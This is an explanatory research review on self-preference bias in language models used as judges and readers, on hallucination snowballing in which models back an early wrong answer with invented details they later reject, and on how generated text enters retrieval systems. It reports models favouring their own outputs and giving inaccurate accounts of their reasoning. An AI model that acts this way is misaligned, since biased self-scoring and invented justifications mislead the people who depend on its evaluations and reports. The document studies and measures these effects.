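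## Does a model favour its own writing as such?

A reader model might also follow a passage simply because the same model wrote it or because it has that model's style, which researchers call self-preference. The experiments described so far can't isolate self-preference, because a fair test has to change the writer and keep the facts the same.

Models usually see no label showing who wrote a passage, so a model that favours its own writing must be responding to something in the text. The most studied possibility is familiar wording.

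### How surprising a text is to a model

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of tokens $t_1$ to $t_m$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right).$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity would be 4. A lower perplexity means the model gave the tokens higher probabilities on average.

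Suppose a model has written "The album was a commercial" and gives "success" a probability of 60%, "failure" 30% and "disappointment" 10%. If the software picks words at those rates, the model's perplexity on its own choices is about 2.5. If human writers would use the same words 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, the model's perplexity on their choices is about 4.2, because they often pick "disappointment", which the model gives the lowest probability.

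More generally, if a source writes with probabilities $h$ and the model expects probabilities $p$, the average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity) is

$$H(h) + D_{\text{KL}}(h \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H(h)$ measures how unpredictable the source's writing is in itself. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the extra surprise caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the source's. It is never negative, and it is zero for the model's own samples. A model's own text is therefore less surprising to it than human text, unless the human text's entropy is lower by more than the divergence. The gap widens if the model always picks the most probable word, which lowers the perplexity of its text in the album example to about 1.7.

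*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found an exception in the small model Ministral-3-8B, for which human-written news summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own. This may be because short news summaries are formulaic.

Text by one model also tends to be unsurprising to others. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* measured the perplexity of passages from Natural Questions using GPT-2, an older model that wrote none of the text. The human-written originals averaged 36.1, GPT-3.5's paraphrases 24.7 and Llama 2 70B's 19.4. A model that favours unsurprising text should therefore favour other models' writing as well as its own.

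### Models as judges of their own answers

Most research on self-preference studies language models as judges, which developers often use to score a text or pick the better of two. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested three models on summaries. The models had some ability to tell their own summaries from those by people and other models, and this ability was correlated with a preference for their own.

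A model may prefer its own summary because it is better, so Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices with people's. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies to the same message. For each judge, they calculated

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other}).$$

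GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, is its bias score, the highest of the eight models tested. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

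The score of 0.52 probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and in the other 278 GPT-4 lost despite being a much stronger model. Many of those may have been close calls or matters of taste, and an unrelated judge might also have disagreed with the voters.

Later studies added comparison judges to deal with this problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared each model with others of similar ability. On the mathematics test MATH500, this removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, seven of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) adjusted for human ratings and the choices of six control judges, and most pairings of a judge with a related model still showed self-preference.

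The effect also varies by developer. *M-GATE* (2026) compared each judge's score for a response with the average score from two other judges. The Google judge favoured responses from Google's models, while any preference the Anthropic and OpenAI judges showed for their own developers' models was negligible or not statistically significant.

### Familiar wording or recognition

Wataoka and colleagues thought that judges might be rewarding low perplexity. They grouped pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and counted how often each judge chose the less surprising reply. As the difference grew, most of the six models they could test chose that reply clearly more often, and four showed a stronger preference for it than people did. The researchers then compared pairs that included one of the judge's own replies with pairs that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the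 six models treated their own replies much like anyone else's.

This is good evidence that familiar wording matters, but the researchers could not test whether low perplexity accounted for GPT-4's bias, the strongest they found, because they could not get that model's probabilities. Another model, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did but slightly undervalued its own.

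A later paper, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), found self-preference even among texts with similarly low perplexity. It measured the bias within the quarter of all outputs that had the lowest perplexity for each judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions. Perplexity may therefore explain nearly all of the effect on the health questions but not on the coding tasks.

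Style is another likely cause. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of three other models and found that both the style of the answers and the judge's later training affected it. According to a review in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), rewriting both answers in one style reduced the preference by a third to a half.

Models cannot reliably recognise their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested models on texts by ten different models. When asked whether they had written a text, most scored below 90%, the score for always answering "no" if each of the ten had written an equal share. When asked to name the author, they did little better than chance.

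Other tests give mixed results. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own writing on several tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another in which models asked to find their own answer just picked the one they thought best. A model may therefore claim a text as its own because it likes it, which could also explain why recognition and preference go together.

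### Passages by other models

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* reports the first direct test with background passages. The researchers repeated their conflict test with every pairing of four readers and four generators. The table gives DiffGR on the Natural Questions items where only the retrieved passage was right and the reader's closed-book answer matched neither passage.

| Reader | Passage by GPT-4 | Passage by GPT-3.5 | Passage by Llama 2 13B | Passage by Llama 2 7B |
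|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Every reader favoured every generator's passages over the retrieved ones, so a reader can favour a generated passage it did not write. Three of the four readers most strongly preferred their own passages. The exception, Llama 2 7B, most strongly preferred those by Llama 2 13B.

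Much of this apparent self-preference extends to closely related models. Averaged over the table, DiffGR was 0.57 for a reader's own passages, 0.54 for passages by the other model from the same developer and 0.43 for passages by the other developer's models. Żatuchin found a similar pattern on the full set of conflicts, with averages of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.39. Related models share much of their training, so they may share both a style and mistakes. A reader could follow a related model's passage because it contains an error that the reader also tends to make.

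The pattern was less regular on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 had a DiffGR of 0.63 with its own passages and 0.69 with those by Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 13B also had a higher DiffGR with Llama 2 7B's passages (0.66) than with its own (0.61).

These comparisons are rough because each pairing used different questions. With GPT-4 as the reader, GPT-4's own passages were wrong in 763 of the Natural Questions conflicts, while Llama 2 7B's were wrong in 1,627. Many of the additional questions were probably easier, and GPT-4 may have known enough to doubt Llama's answers. Leaving out questions that the reader could answer from memory reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A better test would give every generator the same questions and the same wrong answers to argue for.

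### Different writers describing the same thing

Żatuchin found a cleaner test in data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, using the same information as the human-written versions. The same models then chose between each model-written description and the human one. All five models described the same items, and no description depended on the model remembering an answer.

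All five models liked model-written text. Depending on the model choosing, GPT-4's product descriptions won 77% to 95% of the time against human ones, whereas people chose them only 36% of the time. To find out whether models liked their own text even more, Żatuchin split each result into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how often model $j$ chose text by model $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ allows for some models writing more appealing text, and $b_j$ allows for some models choosing model-written text more often. The premium $\gamma$ applies only when a model judges its own writing, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining noise.

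The premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. None of these results was statistically significant, and neither was the combined figure of 1.9 points. The combined test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, so a large premium is unlikely in these data, but a small one is possible.

Presentation order can also distort such results. In these data, Llama 3.1 70B appeared biased against its own product descriptions, choosing them about 20 points less often than other models did. Much of this gap came from its tendency to pick whichever description came first, and the gap disappeared on items where it made the same choice in both orders.

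Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, found a similar shared preference in summaries. Their nine judges, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, rarely chose the human summary, even when the alternative came from a 1-billion-parameter model. This preference generally weakened as the model-written summaries shared more phrases with the human ones. Above a certain level of overlap, the judges often chose whichever summary was in a particular position.

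### When the task is to answer a question

A shared preference for model-written text does not necessarily affect answers to factual questions, which depend on a particular fact. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators* tested this by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase 1,000 human-written passages from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MARCO, a collection of real search queries. The models also invented a false answer to each question, and the true and false answers were then inserted into both the human-written passages and the paraphrases.

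Both models rated the quality of Natural Questions passages from 1 to 5, and both scored paraphrases higher than the human passages. GPT-3.5 gave the human passages an average of 4.00, its own paraphrases 4.13 and Llama 2's 4.19. Llama 2 gave the human passages 3.70, GPT-3.5's paraphrases 3.91 and its own 3.94. Both models rated Llama 2's text highest, which looks more like a shared preference than a preference for their own writing.

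When the researchers asked how suitable a passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 no longer significantly preferred either kind, but Llama 2 still preferred paraphrases. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 rated its own passages with false answers higher (3.31) than human passages with true ones (2.90).

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, also found no preference when they asked about relevance. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite documents matched to search queries, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate 4,000 query-document pairs with both the original and the rewritten document. The rewritten documents did not get higher ratings, and they got slightly more low ones.

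The researchers behind *LLMs are Biased Evaluators* then had each model answer questions from two passages, a true one and a false one. As mentioned earlier, the models usually followed the true human passage instead of their own false one. The paper also includes the reverse test, in which the model's passage was true and the human one false. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reader followed the true passage:

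| Reader and collection | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MARCO | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, MARCO | 67.3 | 68.0 |

Authorship made almost no difference to which passage the readers followed. If the models had favoured their own writing, the second column would be clearly higher than the first, but the two never differ by more than 0.7 points.

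The models may have found these false passages unusually easy to reject. When a wrong name is put into a passage, the other details still point to the right one, as in Xie's sentence that called London the home of the Washington Monument. The models may have used such clues. On the Natural Questions items that it had failed in all five attempts from memory, Llama 2 still chose true passages over false ones 75.4% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 58.6% of the time. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, by contrast, the generators built their passages around the wrong answer from the start.

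### Passages written from the question

The same researchers also asked the models to write a new 100-word passage from each question and its correct answer, instead of paraphrasing an existing passage. GPT-3.5 chose these new passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MARCO. This supports the view that a passage's fit to the question matters more than who wrote it.

Llama 2 70B did not share the preference, choosing such passages 38% of the time on Natural Questions and 57% on MARCO. The experiment used only 100 passages, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 86% to 38%. The result is hard to reconcile with the strong preference that the smaller Llama 2 models showed for their own passages. One difference is that every passage in this test gave the correct answer, so the researchers had to ask the model which passage it had used, and its report may be wrong.

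On Natural Questions, self-preference was stronger when both passages were false. GPT-3.5 chose its own passage over a human one 64.4% of the time when both were false, compared with 56.8% across all pairs in which both were true or both were false. For Llama 2, the figures were 65.0% and 52.1%. A model that recognises neither answer may rely more on style. The models also invented the false answers, so a model's own passage may have contained the error it found more plausible.

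On MARCO, GPT-3.5's preference for its own text stayed between 58% and 59%. Llama 2's rose from 40.6% to 49.6%, which is still no preference. The paper concludes that models tend to believe their own false statements over those of other writers, but only the Natural Questions results clearly support this.

### Whether the answer survives rewriting

An experiment with newer models found no sign that models answer questions better when the text comes from their own model family. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 2,391 questions, each with five Wikipedia documents, at least one of which contained the answer. They compared the original documents with 13 altered versions, some of them written by the larger models Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also checked how often the answer was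 still present after each change.

The table gives some of the results as percentages. "Answer kept" is how often the document known to have contained the answer still contained it, and the other columns give each reader's accuracy.

| Version of the documents | Answer kept | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| Paraphrase by Gemma | 98.9 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.5 |
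| Paraphrase by Llama | 99.2 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Section summaries by Gemma | 97.8 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| Section summaries by Llama | 94.4 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 76.8 |
| Short summary for the question, by Gemma | 95.7 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Short summary for the question, by Llama | 95.2 | 78.3 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| Short extract chosen by matching words | 52.8 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.7 |

Versions that kept the answer usually led to similar accuracy, however much their wording differed. The Llama reader did eight points worse with section summaries by a larger Llama model than with Gemma's, while the Gemma reader did better with Llama's short summaries than with Gemma's. Qwen, which belongs to neither family, also did better with Gemma's section summaries and Llama's short summaries, so text quality explains these results better than a preference for text from the same model family.

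The fourth reader, Mistral Nemo, did not follow the main pattern. Its accuracy rose from 73.9% with the original documents to 77.9% with Gemma's section summaries, although the summaries contained the answer slightly less often. Ross and colleagues could not identify the cause.

These results are compatible with those of *Blinded by Generated Contexts* because the two experiments tested different tasks. Ross and colleagues never gave a reader two versions that supported different answers. A reader can usually find the answer in any wording if it is present and no other passage contradicts it. When a false passage contradicts a true one, wording can affect which the reader follows. The rewriting experiments in *Align Documents to Questions* showed the same pattern.

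### Author labels

Being told who wrote a text could also affect how a model judges it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents that Popov had written without AI. Popov changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

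The judges scored documents from 0 to 10, and their average scores barely changed when a label named their own model family instead of a rival. The difference was −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. The effect on Claude's scores varied widely between documents. Its own label lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 points and raised the score of an exam answer by 0.75.

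In a second experiment, the three models wrote 90 texts and then judged them, with and without labels. Popov estimated what score each judge would give its own family's texts if it had no special preference, based on how it scored other texts and how other judges scored those texts. This table compares the effect of the writing with that of the label:

| Judge | Own family's text, no label | Own label instead of a rival's, on own family's text |
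|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

GPT and Gemini therefore still favoured their own writing in late 2026, while Claude marked its own down. For all three, the writing had a larger effect than the label. A label naming any AI model lowered the scores by about 0.1 points compared with a person's name, so labelling a passage as AI-written is unlikely to make these judges trust it more. But Popov asked about the quality of writing, and the models might respond differently when using a passage as a source of facts.

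### Who supplies the passage

A passage's place in the prompt can affect how much a model relies on it. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six models two passages that supported different answers to the same question, one presented as part of the user's message and the other as a database search result. The passages came from the reading test *SQuAD*. The researchers replaced the answer in one of them and had a model reword that passage without otherwise changing its meaning.

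The models, which included GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, were more likely to give a wrong answer when the user supplied the false passage than when the database did. In the most extreme case, the error rate was about three times as high. A correct passage from the user was also better at overcoming a false one from the database. The newer Llama 3 8B had the same bias, and changing the order of the passages made little difference.

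The passages were otherwise nearly identical, so the models had few other reasons to choose between them. The effect may be smaller when passages differ more. Still, if a generate-then-read system puts a generated passage in the user's message and labels the retrieved text as a search result, the generated passage may gain influence from its position, whichever model wrote it.

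## How one false statement leads to more

Once a model writes a false statement, that statement becomes part of the context for every later word, and the model tends to choose words that fit it. When this leads to more false statements, researchers call it snowballing.

### From a wrong name to a supporting story

In its reply about *The Cardinal*, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer before it wrote the supporting paragraph. Ordinary documents rarely name one man as a film's producer and then describe another, so with Ransohoff's name already in the context, sentences about him had probably become much more likely than sentences about Otto Preminger. ChatGPT went on to write about Filmways, the company Ransohoff co-founded. Those details are true, so the error led to accurate facts about the wrong man rather than more false statements.

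In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, one version of a passage about the Siegfried Line gives the wrong name, "Westwall", and places the line in the First World War. It then says the line was named after Emperor Wilhelm II, whom the Allies supposedly called "Siegfried". The next sentence dates the start of construction to the 1930s, more than a decade after Wilhelm lost his throne. The invented nickname connects the Westwall, the First World War and the name Siegfried, which the passage had already combined by mistake. The model would probably not have invented the nickname without that earlier mistake, although one example can't prove that the mistake was the cause.

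Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a simple way to picture this. For some words $o$ in a model's output and a group of words $s$ in its context, they define the association

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)},$$

which is positive if the model writes $o$ more often when $s$ is present. If each group of words acts independently, the associations add up:

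$$\log P(o \mid \text{context}) = \log P(o) + \sum_{s} \Psi(o, s).$$

In the paper's example, the open model OLMo-7B has to name a singer born in New York. Adding a sentence that says the singer never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to write "Elton John", who composed songs for the film but is English. The words in that sentence are associated with Elton John, even though the sentence is no evidence for him. "Ransohoff" would make "Filmways" more likely in the same way. The example is meant to give an intuition about snowballing, not to test it. Also, the words in a real text are not independent.

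### Claims that models can recognise as false

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) demonstrated and named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The third listed 12 one-way flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The correct answer was always no for the senator and flight questions.

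A model that gets one of these questions wrong has to support its answer with a false detail that the researchers could check, such as a factor, a senator or a flight.

ChatGPT began its reply with "yes" or "no" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7% of the time, so both usually answered before they reasoned. Theoretical results suggest that a transformer can't solve large enough problems about primes or flight connections in the single step that produces a token. On such problems, the opening word is partly a guess, and the explanation has to follow from it.

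GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is actually 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 9677 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 said no. They checked the other false claims in the same way:

| Questions | ChatGPT, wrong answers | ChatGPT, false claim recognised | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, false claim recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 of 500 | 36.9% | 374 of 500 | 92.5% |
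| Senators | 153 of 500 | 64.1% | 435 of 500 | 74.3% |
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 96.6% | 442 of 500 | 94.3% |

According to the paper, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims on average and GPT-4 recognised 87%. ChatGPT's average should be 66%, because the paper's counts for the senator questions (98 of 153) give 64.1%, not the 68.6% it prints.

In one reply, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It correctly added that he graduated from Bowdoin College, but then claimed that he went on to Pennsylvania's law school. As with Wilhelm's nickname, the invented detail reconciles a wrong answer with a fact that the model had learned.

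### Missing knowledge as an explanation

Kalai and colleagues trace fabrication to facts that a model can't reliably learn. That can't fully explain a false claim that the same model rejects a moment later. For example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether 9677 is prime, then wrote that 13 divides it, even though it could correctly identify that claim as false.

Missing knowledge still explains some of the errors. ChatGPT failed to reject its invented factors in nearly two-thirds of the prime-number cases. GPT-4 wrongly said that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College, and repeated the mistake when asked separately.

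The recognition rates may also be too high. The checks concerned false claims, so the right response was usually "no", and a model inclined to say "no" would score well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The paper reports no comparison with true claims, which would show how large this problem is. ChatGPT did not reject everything, though, since it scored only 36.9% on the prime numbers.

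Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the order of answer and reasoning mattered by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. ChatGPT's errors fell from 902 of the 1,500 questions to 141, and GPT-4's from 1,251 to 58. This fits the idea that committing to an answer early causes many of the errors. But reasoning first also gives a model more steps in which to work out the answer, so the test doesn't show that the order alone caused the improvement.

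Mistakes within the reasoning could still lead to more mistakes. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights from city E, when there were two. To match that count, it then invented a flight to city C. In a separate session, it answered that this flight did not exist. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, 55 included a claim that it rejected when asked separately. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 write that it had made a mistake and revise its answer in only a few cases.

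A model can commit to an answer early even when it writes a background passage before its final answer. Generated passages often give an answer in their first sentence, and the model then has to support it in the rest of the passage, much as GPT-4 does when it explains a "yes" or "no" it has already given.

### Mistakes in the history of a long task

Long texts usually contain more errors than short ones even if no error causes another. If each of $t$ claims is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all are correct is $p^t$. At 99% per claim, that chance falls to about one half after 69 claims. Errors snowball only if $p$ falls after a mistake.

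Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for such a fall with a task that needs no outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models did not reason before each reply, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

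The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Because they controlled the history, this is stronger evidence that earlier errors cause later ones than a count of errors in ordinary text would be.

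It also suggests a different mechanism from the one in Zhang's experiment. An invented factor supports the answer "not prime", but a wrong total does not require the next addition to be wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict the next token learn to continue a text as it has gone so far, so many mistakes in the text make further mistakes more likely.

Larger models were no less prone to this problem. Models that reasoned at length before replying did not seem to be affected by their earlier mistakes, so the effect is less worrying for newer systems that work this way. The experiment planted errors in the model's own turns, so it can't show whether a model would handle the same errors better in a user's message. Zhang's checks don't settle that either, because the new session changed both the context of a claim and the question asked about it.

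### One unsupported claim after another

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in ordinary factual writing. Open models answered 401 prompts on a wide range of subjects. Claude then split each answer into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and labelled each claim supported or unsupported. For each pair of neighbouring claims, Chakrabarti compared how often the second was unsupported after an unsupported claim ($U$) and after a supported one ($S$):

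$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(U_{\text{next}} \mid U)}{P(U_{\text{next}} \mid S)}.$$

Unsupported claims would cluster even without snowballing, because a model knows some subjects better than others. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti also calculated the ratio using only answers with both kinds of claim. These are the results for four models in the Qwen3 family:

| Model size | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Difference | Relative risk |
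|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The ratio grows with model size, but from 1.7B upwards the difference stays at about 20 points. The ratio keeps rising in that range because larger models make fewer unsupported claims after a supported one. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because 74% of its claims after a supported claim were already unsupported. The 8B model made unsupported claims less often after an unsupported claim than the 0.6B model did after a supported one.

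The increase with model size was also less regular when the software always picked the most probable token, as it did for the passages in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. On 32 prompts, the relative risk was 1.43 for the 0.6B model, 2.14 for the 4B model and 1.79 for a 14B model.

These ratios fit snowballing but don't prove it. An answer may move from a topic the model usually gets right, such as a politician's career, to one it often gets wrong, such as the politician's childhood. Several claims in a row could then be unsupported because of the topic, without one causing the next.

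### Uncertainty that soon disappears

Chakrabarti also measured how uncertain the models were as they wrote, using the entropy of their probabilities for the next token. For comparison, a stronger model from the same family scored the same candidates. If $p_M$ is the first model's probability for a token $x$ and $p_O$ the stronger model's, their disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x).$$

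Chakrabarti calls the variance of $\delta$ across the candidates "risk". It is high when the model badly overrates some tokens and underrates others, by the stronger model's standard.

Both entropy and risk jumped at the first unsupported claim in an answer. Entropy then lost half of its rise in less than one token, while the standard deviation of $\delta$ took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do the same. In the 8B model, entropy rose from 0.57 before the claim to 1.39 at its start, then settled at 0.63. The standard deviation rose from 0.75 to 1.51 and settled at 0.82, so the lasting increase was small.

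ChatGPT may similarly have been uncertain which producer to name, but once it had written "Martin", "Ransohoff" would have been easy to predict. Low uncertainty at that point shows only that the continuation is predictable, so the claim may still be false. This makes fabrications harder to detect by measuring a model's uncertainty. One such method samples many answers and checks whether they agree with a claim. Its warning signal was 28% to 34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one.

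### An attempt to break the chain

To test for cause and effect, Chakrabarti ran each model alongside a stronger one and changed its probabilities while it wrote. The program waited for a point where the stronger model favoured a token that the first model seriously underrated. For about two tokens, it then replaced the first model's probabilities with

$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}.$$

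Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement between the two models. The squared term makes tokens less likely when disagreement about them is far from that average, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The program chose $\nu$ to keep the average the same. The aim was to reduce the risk without simply moving the model closer to the stronger one.

The model then continued writing, and Claude checked the remaining claims. The unsupported share fell by between 35% and 74% across six models. It fell from 60.6% to 39.4% in OLMo-3-7B, from 34.6% to 12.8% in Qwen3-8B, and from 45.7% to 11.9% in Llama-3.2-3B. Increasing the risk instead gave little or no benefit in the four models where the program could do so, which suggests that disturbing the text alone was not enough.

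These reductions don't measure the effect of snowballing alone, because the program stepped in about 16 to 48 times per answer and could prevent new mistakes as well as those that grew out of earlier ones. It also relied on a stronger model to identify the risky tokens. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes those results as an upper limit rather than the performance of a method ready for use.

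A narrower test applied the change only between two consecutive unsupported claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second claims. But Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was unsupported without the change, so anything that made the model choose its words again would have replaced some of those claims with supported ones. In the 8B model's ordinary writing, half of the claims that followed an unsupported one were supported. The change prevented only 33% to 39% of the second unsupported claims in that model, so choosing words again could account for the whole effect there.

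### Whether larger models are less reliable

The paper's abstract opens by claiming that "Bigger language models are less reliable." The paper's main evidence is how much the share of unsupported statements rises between the start and the end of an answer. The table shows the results for biographies from the FActScore test. The share at the end can be calculated from the first two columns.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Supported overall |
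|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 8.7% |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 13.4% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 28.1% |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 47.5% |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 67.2% |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 65.1% |

The unsupported share more than triples in the 32B model but ends at about 45%, while in the 0.6B model it stays at 97%. Someone who wanted an accurate biography would be much better off with the larger model throughout.

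Comparing relative rises in the share of unsupported claims makes accurate models look bad because they have more room to get worse. The 1.7B model's share started at 90.1%, so it could rise by at most 11%. The odds, meaning the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, have no such ceiling. In Chakrabarti's fit, the odds rose over an answer by about 2.3-fold in the 1.7B model, 5.9-fold in the 4B model, 3.0-fold in the 14B model and 5.2-fold in the 32B model. From 4B upwards, the rise did not increase steadily with model size.

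Later claims may also be harder to get right. A biography often starts with well-known facts and moves on to obscure ones, so accuracy could fall even if earlier mistakes didn't influence later ones. Larger models wrote shorter runs of fabrications. After the first fabrication in a run, the 0.6B model added about six more and the 8B model about two.

The concern is better supported on subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, where the 32B model started with 45.0% of its claims unsupported and ended at about 85%, not far below the 0.6B model's 92%. The 14B model ended at about 70%. A larger model can therefore lose much of its advantage in the course of a long answer. Chakrabarti tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

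### From the passage to the answer

Snowballing helps explain why the details in a generated passage fit its wrong answer. Xie's experiments with coherent false passages suggest that this consistency makes a passage more convincing.

Commitment explains less about why a reader then follows the generated passage over a retrieved one. In a generate-then-read system, the reader starts a new reply, which contains no earlier statements to stay consistent with. Readers also followed passages written by other models. In Zhang's new sessions, a model could often reject its own false claim, but the researchers asked about the claim directly, whereas a reader gets only the original question and an instruction to use the passage.

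Commitment probably matters more when a model writes the background and the answer in a single reply, or when an agent continues from its own notes, because the wrong name is already in the text the model is continuing.

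## Where self-written text enters question-answering systems

The conflict tests give a generated passage directly to a reader. In working systems, generated text can also enter in less obvious ways. A program may use it to search and then discard it, or a search may return a web page that a model wrote. Agents, which are systems that let a model work through a task in many steps, also save notes and reread them later.

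### A passage written only for searching

A question often uses very different words from the document that answers it, which makes the document hard to find. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by searching with an imagined answer. Its method, HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), gives a language model the question and an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question". The retriever Contriever converts the resulting paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and finds the real documents with the most similar embeddings. The reader gets only these real documents.

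HyDE can also combine the question $q$ with several generated passages $\hat{d}_1, \dots, \hat{d}_N$. If $f$ is the encoder, the search vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[f(q) + \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat{d}_k)\right].$$

A real document's score is the inner product of $v$ and the document's embedding, which equals the document's average similarity to the question and the generated passages. With three passages, a false name that appears in only one of them can affect only a quarter of the score.

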